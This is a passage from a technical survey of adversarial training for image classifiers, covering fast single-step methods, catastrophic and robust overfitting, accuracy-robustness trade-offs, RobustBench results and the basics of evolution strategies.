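The trainer divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of updates constant. On CIFAR-10, free training with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. The free-trained network had 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, while the PGD-trained network had 87.25% and 45.84%.

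The repeats have drawbacks. The network sees the same images several times in a row and makes fewer passes through the dataset, and the attack is always one weight update out of date. Raising $m$ from 2 to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.45% to 83.94% but raised robust accuracy from 33.92% to 46.31%.

On ImageNet, free training produced a less robust network than PGD training with only 2 steps. At a budget of 4/255, a 50-layer network reached 31.8% robust accuracy after 3,016 minutes of free training and 36.3% after 10,435 minutes of 2-step PGD training. A 152-layer network reached 36.0% with free training. By the ratio above, that would take about 7,200 minutes, which is still less than 2-step PGD training on the smaller network, although the larger network also takes more compute to run afterwards. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training for all its adversarially trained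 models.

### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues returned to training with FGSM, although the networks Mądry and colleagues had trained that way had 0% accuracy under PGD. They started the attack from a random point within the budget and changed the size of its single step to $1.25\epsilon$, clipping the result to the budget. An epoch of this training takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs.

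They also borrowed two general speed-ups from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. One is a learning rate that rises steadily from zero and then falls back, which cuts the number of epochs needed. The other is doing much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. With both speed-ups, their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were as follows, with robust accuracy measured under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts:

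| Training method | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than FGSM training with a random start when both used the same speed-ups. This doesn't quite support their conclusion that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. The conclusion does hold when the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017.

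The headline comparison, 6 minutes against 80 hours, also overstates the benefit of the single step. Most of the saving came from the speed-ups and a smaller network, which help PGD training too. To reach 45% robust accuracy, FGSM training needed 6.3 minutes and 7-step PGD training 17.5, so the single step was a little under three times as fast with everything else equal. Free training took 17.4 minutes, about as long as PGD, because it needed 80 epochs where PGD needed 10.

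On ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, fast training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, about the same as free training reached in 52 hours. Fast training had lower clean accuracy, at 60.9% against 64.4%. Wong and colleagues also checked robustness on MNIST without relying on an attack. For two small networks and a budget of 0.1, they calculated the exact share of images whose classification no allowed change could alter. That share was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

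### Catastrophic overfitting

Two rows of the table show a robust accuracy of 0.00%, although the only differences are in the starting point or the step size. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well for a while, and then accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. (Robust overfitting is a different problem, a slower loss of robustness on new images that also affects PGD training.)

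A single step allows this because it relies on the loss being nearly linear within the budget. Suppose that along the FGSM direction the loss is 0.1 at the original image, rises to 3 halfway to the edge of the budget, and falls back to 0.1 at the edge. FGSM goes straight to the edge, where the loss is 0.1, so the weight update has little to correct. An attack that takes steps of a quarter of the budget would land on the peak. Training on FGSM examples can create this shape, because the shape lowers the training loss just as well as real robustness does.

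Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues argue that it adds variety. Without it, FGSM starts from the original image and moves practically every pixel value by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so the network never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that variety isn't crucial, and that a random start helps because it makes the change shorter on average, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate.

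Both explanations fit the table. If the starting point is independent of the gradient's sign, a step of $1.25\epsilon$ leaves three eighths of the pixel values short of the edge, and the whole change is about 11% shorter than FGSM's. A step of $2\epsilon$ puts every value at the edge, and training collapses again. Testing plain FGSM with a smaller step separates the two explanations, because the smaller step makes the changes shorter but no more varied. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found no catastrophic overfitting when FGSM took steps of 4/255 from the original image, which favours the second explanation.

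A random start stops being enough as the perturbation budget grows, as expected if distance is the problem. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% robust accuracy for FGSM training with a random start and 30.65% for 10-step PGD training.

### Remedies for the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy drops. Wong and colleagues detected the drop by testing the model against PGD on a small batch during training. Stopping then raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training from 0% to 38.86%, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

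*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise and treats it as part of the training data instead of part of the attack. As De Palma and colleagues describe it, the noise typically covers twice the budget in each direction, the FGSM step has size $\epsilon$, and the method doesn't clip the result back to the budget. A training image can therefore end up as far as $3\epsilon$ from the original. N-FGSM takes no more compute than FGSM with a random start and keeps some robustness at larger budgets, but De Palma and colleagues note that defending against strong attacks still requires an explicit penalty on non-linearity. One such penalty grows as the input gradients at the original image and at a nearby altered image diverge in direction. Training with it requires differentiating an input gradient with respect to the weights, which uses up part of the time saved.

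De Palma and colleagues tried a different penalty, based on interval bound propagation. This method tracks the range of values each unit in the network could take under any allowed change to the input, which gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss. Mixing this limit into the loss prevented catastrophic overfitting with single-step attacks, and in a limited set of their experiments it matched or beat 5-step PGD training. They also propose a substitute that takes less computation, needing only one extra network evaluation.

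These remedies address attacks whose changes are the wrong size, and they don't carry over to every threat model. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attackers who can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Training with a one-step attack gave 0.0% robust accuracy, against 36.2% for a 20-step attack. The single step chose the wrong pixels, so shrinking its changes didn't find the missed examples, and the usual remedies were ineffective or insufficient. Zhong and colleagues narrowed the gap by training with softened labels and a TRADES-like loss. Single-step training is still unsettled in 2026, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

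### Replacing the search with fixed directions

Johnson and Rim drop the inner search altogether. By zeroing negative values, a layer of ReLU units in effect adds the correction $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell) - z_\ell$ to the layer's values $z_\ell$. Johnson and Rim pass this correction through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed:

$$\phi_\ell(x) = A_L \cdots A_{\ell+1}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell) - z_\ell\right)$$

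Here $A_{\ell+1}, \ldots, A_L$ are the later layers without their ReLUs. The result $\phi_\ell$ is a direction in the space of class scores, and training penalises the network if moving its scores $f(x)$ along that direction changes its prediction:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[H(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_\ell H\big(f(x) + \gamma\,\phi_\ell(x),\ p(x)\big)\right]$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy between a list of scores and a target, $p(x)$ is the network's own prediction for the clean image, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ is a random number between −1 and 1, redrawn for each update. The method doesn't require an input gradient, although the weight update still uses backpropagation. It is named after Householder reflections, the mirror reflections that Johnson and Rim use to describe what the ReLUs do.

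Related directions in image space do seem to matter for attacks. A small convolutional network on MNIST has seven of them, in a space of 784 dimensions. When Johnson and Rim removed the components along these seven directions from AutoAttack's changes to the images, its success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

An epoch took 12.7 seconds, which by their timing formula equals about 2.8 PGD steps. This is 8.7 times faster than 40-step PGD training, but slower than single-step training, which took 7.8 seconds. They trained all the defended networks with a relative $\ell_2$ budget of 0.075, meaning that the change may be up to 7.5% as long as the image itself, and tested them with AutoAttack:

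| Test budget | Undefended | Householder | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| Relative $\ell_2$, 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| Relative $\ell_2$, 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| Relative $\ell_2$, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| Relative $\ell_2$, 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
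| $\ell_\infty$, 0.10 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.15 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches 3-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.020 and 40-step training up to 0.012. But at 0.020 the undefended network already classifies 98.63% of images correctly, so matching PGD training there involves only a few dozen of the 10,000 test images. The comparison at the training budget is more informative, and there the method achieves about four fifths of the improvement that 40-step PGD training does. It falls further behind at larger budgets, as expected, because its directions only describe the network close to the original image.

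The timing also doesn't include all the training runs: Johnson and Rim picked their network from 25, each with different random starting weights. The penalty takes longer to compute as the number of layers grows. They tested only on MNIST and don't claim that the results extend to larger images.

### Starting with ordinary training

Using PGD for only some of the epochs also shortens training. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on clean images for the first 20 of 100 epochs and used 20-step PGD for the rest. They call this Adversarial Evolution Training, but it is unrelated to evolution strategies. A clean epoch took 19 seconds and an adversarial one 124, so training took 17% less time than with PGD in every epoch. Replacing 10 adversarial epochs with clean ones saved 8%, and replacing 30 saved 25%.

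On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed (36.23% and 36.21%). The model gained most of its robustness within a few epochs of switching to adversarial examples. In a separate comparison, robust accuracy stayed at about 40% with up to 30 epochs of ordinary training, but fell to 37% with 50 and 35% with 60. On MNIST, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.74% to 46.49%.

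These baselines are weak, since a PGD-trained network from 2018 reached 44.04% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A better-tuned baseline might gain less from the ordinary epochs. The possible saving is small in any case, because replacing 30 of 100 epochs would cut computation by at most 30%, even if the ordinary epochs required none.

### Which part of the cost objection still stands?

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarial training takes about twice the compute of ordinary training if a loss of several points of robust accuracy is acceptable. It is therefore no longer fair to reject it for needing eight times the compute. The compute an evolution strategy needs depends on how many perturbed copies of the network it scores per update, and should be compared with the twofold figure.

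The objection is stronger for trainers who want those points back, or who face larger perturbation budgets or sparse attacks, because they need either more PGD steps or penalties that use up some of the saved compute. The faster methods also don't reduce the size of the networks and datasets behind the best results, and training at that size would take a lot of compute even without attacks.

Testing also still takes a lot of computation, because a multi-step attack is needed to detect whether single-step training has collapsed. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that researchers recommend at least 1,000 PGD steps per image for a careful test. The paper's method stops PGD when it returns to a point it has already visited, which cuts the number of steps by up to 96%. The measured robust accuracy doesn't change,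 because PGD with a fixed step size would only repeat the same points from there.

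## What does PGD training give up, and where does it stop working?

PGD training makes a network worse at classifying ordinary images. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, the wide network's clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Robust accuracy on new images also tends to fall late in training, and further gains take enormous amounts of data. The protection often fails against changes the trainer didn't plan for. A different optimiser, such as an evolution strategy, could help only with problems caused by how PGD training searches for weights, not with those that follow from the min-max objective.

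### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that for some data it must. Their example is a toy problem in which each input has a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

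The first feature is strong and agrees with the label in, say, 95% of cases. The others are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$, where $y$ is the label and $\eta$ is small. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But their average has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

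An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their average then centres on $-0.03y$, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, then:

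$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

To see why, take inputs whose strong feature is $+1$ and whose weak features lean towards $-1$. They make up 5% of the clean inputs labelled $-1$, but 95% of the attacked inputs labelled $+1$, and nothing in an input shows which group it came from. A classifier that gets at most 1% of clean inputs wrong can answer $+1$ on at most a fifth of these inputs, so it gets at most 19% of the attacked inputs labelled $+1$ right this way. The other 5% of those attacked inputs look like typical clean inputs labelled $-1$, so getting them right would reduce clean accuracy even more.

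This limit comes from the distribution, so more data can't remove it. Tsipras and colleagues also show that a linear classifier that minimises an ordinary loss on this distribution has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while one that minimises the worst-case loss has clean and robust accuracy both equal to $p$.

There is some evidence that real images behave similarly. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one ignores them. They also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce, most clearly on MNIST, because the attacked images act as extra data. With more images, the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

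Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the conflict isn't inherent in real image datasets, because images of different classes are well separated. If any two images of different classes are more than $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each point the class of the nearest image is right everywhere within $r$ of an image. Yang and colleagues prove that a function that changes only slowly near each image can be both accurate and robust. They blame the observed gap on training methods that fail to produce such functions or generalise poorly, and report better generalisation after adding dropout, which switches off random units during training.

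However, separation within a dataset does not prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Samples from the toy problem are well separated, because two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, while the budget is only 0.06. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from that problem. Human vision is better evidence, since people usually recognise the altered photographs. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that has to give up those features may lose accuracy.

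How much accuracy networks must lose on real photographs to become robust has to be measured, and so far more data has reduced the loss. The RobustBench list maintained by Croce and colleagues includes two networks from the same 2020 paper with the same architecture, one trained with extra images and one without. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. They could not have raised both if the first network had already reached the limit set by the trade-off. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and it stresses the amount of training data.

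The remaining gap in clean accuracy is larger than it looks on the leaderboard. The first-place network has 93.68% clean accuracy, about one point less than the ordinary network on the same list, but the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without the 300 million synthetic images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, so the most robust network still gives up about six points.

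### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during PGD training, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then falls for the rest of training, although the loss on attacked training images keeps going down. By contrast, ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get much worse, when training continues after they fit the training set.

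| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figure varied by about nine points over the last five epochs of training. With $\ell_2$ budgets, the drop on the first three datasets was smaller, between 1.2 and 5.7 points.

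The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from when robust accuracy peaked. Using test results to find that peak would inflate the reported score, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. An 18-layer CIFAR-10 network chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% at its peak on the test set.

Early stopping may also explain some of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47% for the original PGD-trained network, and the improvement seemed to come from its new loss. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% under the same kind of attack from ordinary PGD training, just by stopping at the right time. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The two methods also had similar accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, the leaderboard in RobustBench's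 *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed the early-stopped network at 53.42% and the TRADES network at 53.08%, although the early-stopped network was wider.

Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights, covering part of each image, and blending pairs of images. With each of these, the 18-layer network finished training at 44.8% to 51.2% robust accuracy, lower than with early stopping alone. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and reached a lower peak robust accuracy. Larger networks were more robust overall, but also lost robustness late in training. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 more images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy.

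It is still unclear why PGD training overfits so badly. Dong and colleagues suggest that the network fits the single adversarial example PGD finds for each image and neglects others nearby. Another possibility is that training ends in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. Adversarial weight perturbation tests this by training the network to withstand harmful changes to its weights as well as its inputs. On the 2020 leaderboard, a network trained this way without extra data had 56.17% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for TRADES with the same architecture. This result fits the second explanation, though weight perturbation may help for other reasons too.

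Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, for well-separated data and a suitable budget, infinitely many large networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still have low robust error on new data. They conclude that overfitting doesn't have to make test robustness collapse, though some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it doesn't show whether PGD training would ever find one.

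### How far can data and compute take it?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what would happen if researchers simply kept scaling up. They trained eight sizes of the same kind of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. All the networks trained against a 10-step PGD attack with the TRADES loss, and Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a curve to the losses on attacked test images. For synthetic data as good as real CIFAR-10 images, the curve is:

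$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ does not, so the loss cannot fall below $E$. Both $B$ and $E$ are higher with lower-quality images.

According to the curve, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same compute, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point more. Bartoldson and colleagues then used a larger compute budget to train the network that leads RobustBench with 73.71%.

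It forecasts that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, even with unlimited compute and unlimited, perfect data. Reaching human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

The forecast extends nearly nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run, so it deserves some suspicion. In its favour, the curve predicted results for two image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit, and a second formula gave a similar floor. But the curve describes one family of networks trained in one way. A better training method could have a different curve, which is why they call for new algorithms and architectures.

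To find out where the floor comes from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. On average, they got about 64% right. If people would also get the other 7,371 right, human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

That agreement is less exact than it looks. If people got only 95% of the other images right, their total would be about 87%. The figure also doesn't measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool them, because these attacks targeted the network. And the estimate is rough because there were only three participants, all from the research team.

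The individual images are stronger evidence than the average. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the record network's 2,629 failures under AutoAttack invalid, meaning that the altered picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of these invalid images, the attack had produced a picture of something else, and most of the human participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. When they removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. So more than a quarter of the network's failures are arguably mistakes in the test. The 8/255 budget is based on the assumption that changes this small never alter what a picture shows, which is false for these images.

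### Where RobustBench stands in 2026

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy under the 8/255 budget rose from 44% for the 2017 network to 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020, 70.69% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The 2024 network still led in April 2026. The second-place network, at 73.10%, has the same architecture but was modified after training.

Two further entries recover clean accuracy by mixing the outputs of two networks. The better one has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. A user who cares about ordinary images can gain about 1.5 points of clean accuracy over the leader by giving up 4 points of robustness, but must run two large networks.

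Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, still attribute the strongest results to adversarial training and to purification, which cleans up an image before it is classified. Their method uses neither. They train a network of coupled oscillators, first to predict one altered view of an image from another and then to classify images, and report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If this holds up, high robustness doesn't require training on adversarial examples.

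But the figure isn't comparable with the leader's 73.71%. The network starts from random internal states, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, and RobustBench excludes such models. The network's clean accuracy is also lower than that of the large adversarially trained networks. Its robustness drops sharply when each oscillator has four dimensions instead of two, although clean accuracy improves. Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for misleading gradients, but other researchers need to test the network with their own attacks before the result can count against adversarial training.

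### Protection against the wrong changes

All these robust accuracies were measured on the same kind of change the network trained on. The usual $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets each include changes that the other excludes, so low loss on one doesn't guarantee low loss on the other.

In Johnson and Rim's MNIST experiments, training against $\ell_2$ changes gave some protection against $\ell_\infty$ changes. After 40-step PGD training, their network kept about 48% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.15, compared with 0% for an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues' network, which had trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes, kept about 89% at twice that budget. The size of the changes explains part of the difference, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.15 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 4.2, at least twice the $\ell_2$ budget for any image.

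PGD training can make a network worse at handling image changes that no attacker chose. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for three networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. Fog is an unfavourable case, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions. They point to explanations based on spatial frequency, which is how finely a pattern varies across the picture. Fog changes an image smoothly over large areas, unlike fine pixel noise.

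Pixel budgets don't cover rotations and shifts. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, points out that moving a digit by a few pixels hardly changes it for a person but greatly changes its pixel values. Where a white stroke moves onto black background, the pixel changes by nearly the full range, well over the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. The min-max objective still applies if the attacker chooses an angle, a shift and a scale instead of a change to each pixel. But the loss has so many peaks as a function of these few numbers that gradient steps rarely find a bad transformation. Barbany Mayor therefore searches for the worst one with an evolution strategy, and reports that training on the transformed images gives robust networks. In these experiments, training on random transformations did worse than ordinary training.

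The obvious answer is to add more kinds of change to the training attack, but that makes the training problem harder, whatever method the trainer uses. For any fixed weights, giving the attacker more options can only raise the worst-case loss or leave it the same. So the lowest worst-case loss that any network can reach can't go down either.

### Which limits would another optimiser share?

The threat model covers only small $\ell_\infty$ changes, so minimising the worst-case loss over them need not protect against rotations or fog, whichever optimiser is used. The invalid images are also a problem for any optimiser, because no amount of training can make a network reliably recover a label that the picture no longer shows.

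Some loss of clean accuracy may also be unavoidable. In the toy problem, even the exact minimiser of the worst-case loss classifies only 95% of clean inputs correctly, when 99.9% is possible. Nobody knows how large the unavoidable loss is for photographs. The gains from extra images suggest that much of the loss seen in 2017 was avoidable, but a new optimiser using the same 50,000 images wouldn't automatically achieve those gains.

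It is harder to tell whether robust overfitting comes from the optimiser or the training objective. The training loss is still falling when it happens, so a stronger optimiser could make it worse. But Shi and colleagues found that networks with almost the same low training loss can perform very differently on new images, so it matters which of them training reaches. Early stopping raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points without any change to the loss or the data.

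Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, provide further evidence that the path training takes affects robustness. They started with a thinner version of an 18-layer network and added units during adversarial training until it reached the standard size. It achieved 56.52% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.70% for a network trained at full size from the start. They also smoothed the training with respect to the weights, so the gain can't all be attributed to growth, and 20-step PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack. Still, a gain of nearly five points suggests that an optimiser which favours different solutions could improve robustness with the same data.

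Other problems come directly from using gradients to attack the inputs, such as the extra passes through the network for every PGD step, the collapse of single-step training, and the failure to find bad rotations. Another search method could avoid them without changing the objective, as Barbany Mayor's does for rotations. That method uses an evolution strategy only to attack the input, searching over at most six numbers per image, and still trains the network's millions of weights with ordinary gradients.

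## How does an evolution strategy train a neural network?

An evolution strategy can also search over the weights by scoring many randomly changed copies of the network. In ordinary training, backpropagation computes the exact direction of improvement for each batch. An evolution strategy has to estimate that direction from the scores alone, and the estimate is very poor when there are millions of weights. Even so, since 2025 researchers have used the method on language models with billions of weights, mostly models already trained with backpropagation.

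### The algorithm

Let $\theta$ be the network's $d$ weights and $F(\theta)$ its score, where higher is better. For an image classifier, the score could be minus the average loss on a batch, or just the number of images it gets right. The trainer chooses a noise size $\sigma$, a step size $\alpha$ and a population size $N$, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw $N$ perturbations $\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_N$. Each is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
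2. Score $N$ copies of the network with weights $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, and call the scores $F_i$.
3. Normalise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives $Z_i$.
4. Add the weighted average of the perturbations to the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

The update moves the weights in the direction of perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this version to fine-tune language models. An earlier version, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), replaces the scores with their ranks, so that one extreme score can't dominate the update, and tests perturbations in pairs, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$.

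### Where the update comes from

The update estimates a gradient, but of a slightly different objective. Instead of the score at $\theta$, take the average score of all its noisy copies:

$$\bar F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right] = \int F(w)\, p_\theta(w)\, dw$$

Here $p_\theta(w)$ is the density of the normal distribution with centre $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which is proportional to $\exp(-\|w-\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. On the right-hand side, $\theta$ appears only in this density, whose gradient is $p_\theta(w)\,(w-\theta)/\sigma^2$. Since $w - \theta = \sigma\epsilon$, the gradient of the whole average is:

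$$\nabla \bar F(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right] \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

This derivation never differentiates $F$. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the expected result, because the perturbations average to zero, but it removes a lot of noise. If every score is close to 1,000, the raw sum is mostly 1,000 times a random vector. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation only changes the length of the step, and the factor $1/\sigma$ is included in $\alpha$.

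Salimans and colleagues describe the averaging as a Gaussian blur. Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and classifies an image correctly only when $w > 0$. At $w = -0.1$ the score is 0 and so is its slope, so the gradient doesn't show which way to change $w$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 16% of the copies have a weight above zero, and the blurred score has a slope of about 2.4. A trainer can therefore maximise accuracy directly, even though accuracy changes only in jumps.

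Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that under mild conditions the expected update converges to the ordinary gradient as networks grow, provided the noise scale $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. In that case an evolution strategy is a noisy form of gradient training. If it finds different networks, the reason must be larger perturbations or the randomness of the estimate.

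### One update by hand

Take the score $F(\theta) = -(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, which is highest at $(0, 0)$. The current weights are $(0.5, 0)$, with a score of $-0.25$. Let $\sigma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $N = 4$, and replace the random draws with two mirrored pairs of typical length:

| Perturbation | Weights of the copy | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | −3.25 | −1 |
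| (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −1) | −1.25 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | (1.5, −1) | −3.25 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | −1.25 | +1 |

The scores have mean $-2.25$ and standard deviation 1. The weighted average of the perturbations is $(-1, 0)$, which here equals the true gradient. The new weights are $(0.4, 0)$, and the score rises to $-0.16$. The update improved the network even though all four copies scored worse than the original, because it depends only on the differences between the copies' scores.

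With just the first pair, the weighted average would be $(-1, -1)$. This moves the first weight in the right direction but also moves the second unnecessarily. The weights would become $(0.4, -0.1)$, with a score of $-0.17$, so the update would still help. The unwanted movement is small with two weights, but it becomes the main problem with millions.

### What the method needs

The trainer only needs to score a network, so the network can contain parts that backpropagation can't handle, such as whole-number weights or a module that picks one region of an image and ignores the rest. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per evaluation, and possibly a much larger share of the memory.

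But each update takes $N$ evaluations. If a forward pass takes a third of the arithmetic of an ordinary training step, scoring 30 copies on the same images takes about ten times as much arithmetic as that step. Single-step adversarial training takes about twice as much, so the evolution strategy needs more computation even when it trains only on unattacked images.

An evolution strategy is easier to spread over many machines than backpropagation, however. With backpropagation, the machines have to exchange whole gradients, which contain one number per weight. In an evolution strategy, machines that share their random seeds can regenerate each other's perturbations, so each machine only has to send its scores.

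### Related methods with similar names

The earliest evolution strategy, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. Genetic algorithms also keep the best candidates, then mutate or combine them. In the worked example, keeping only the best candidate would have made no progress, because all four copies scored below the parent. Qiu and colleagues note that other researchers have used a genetic algorithm on networks of up to about four million weights.

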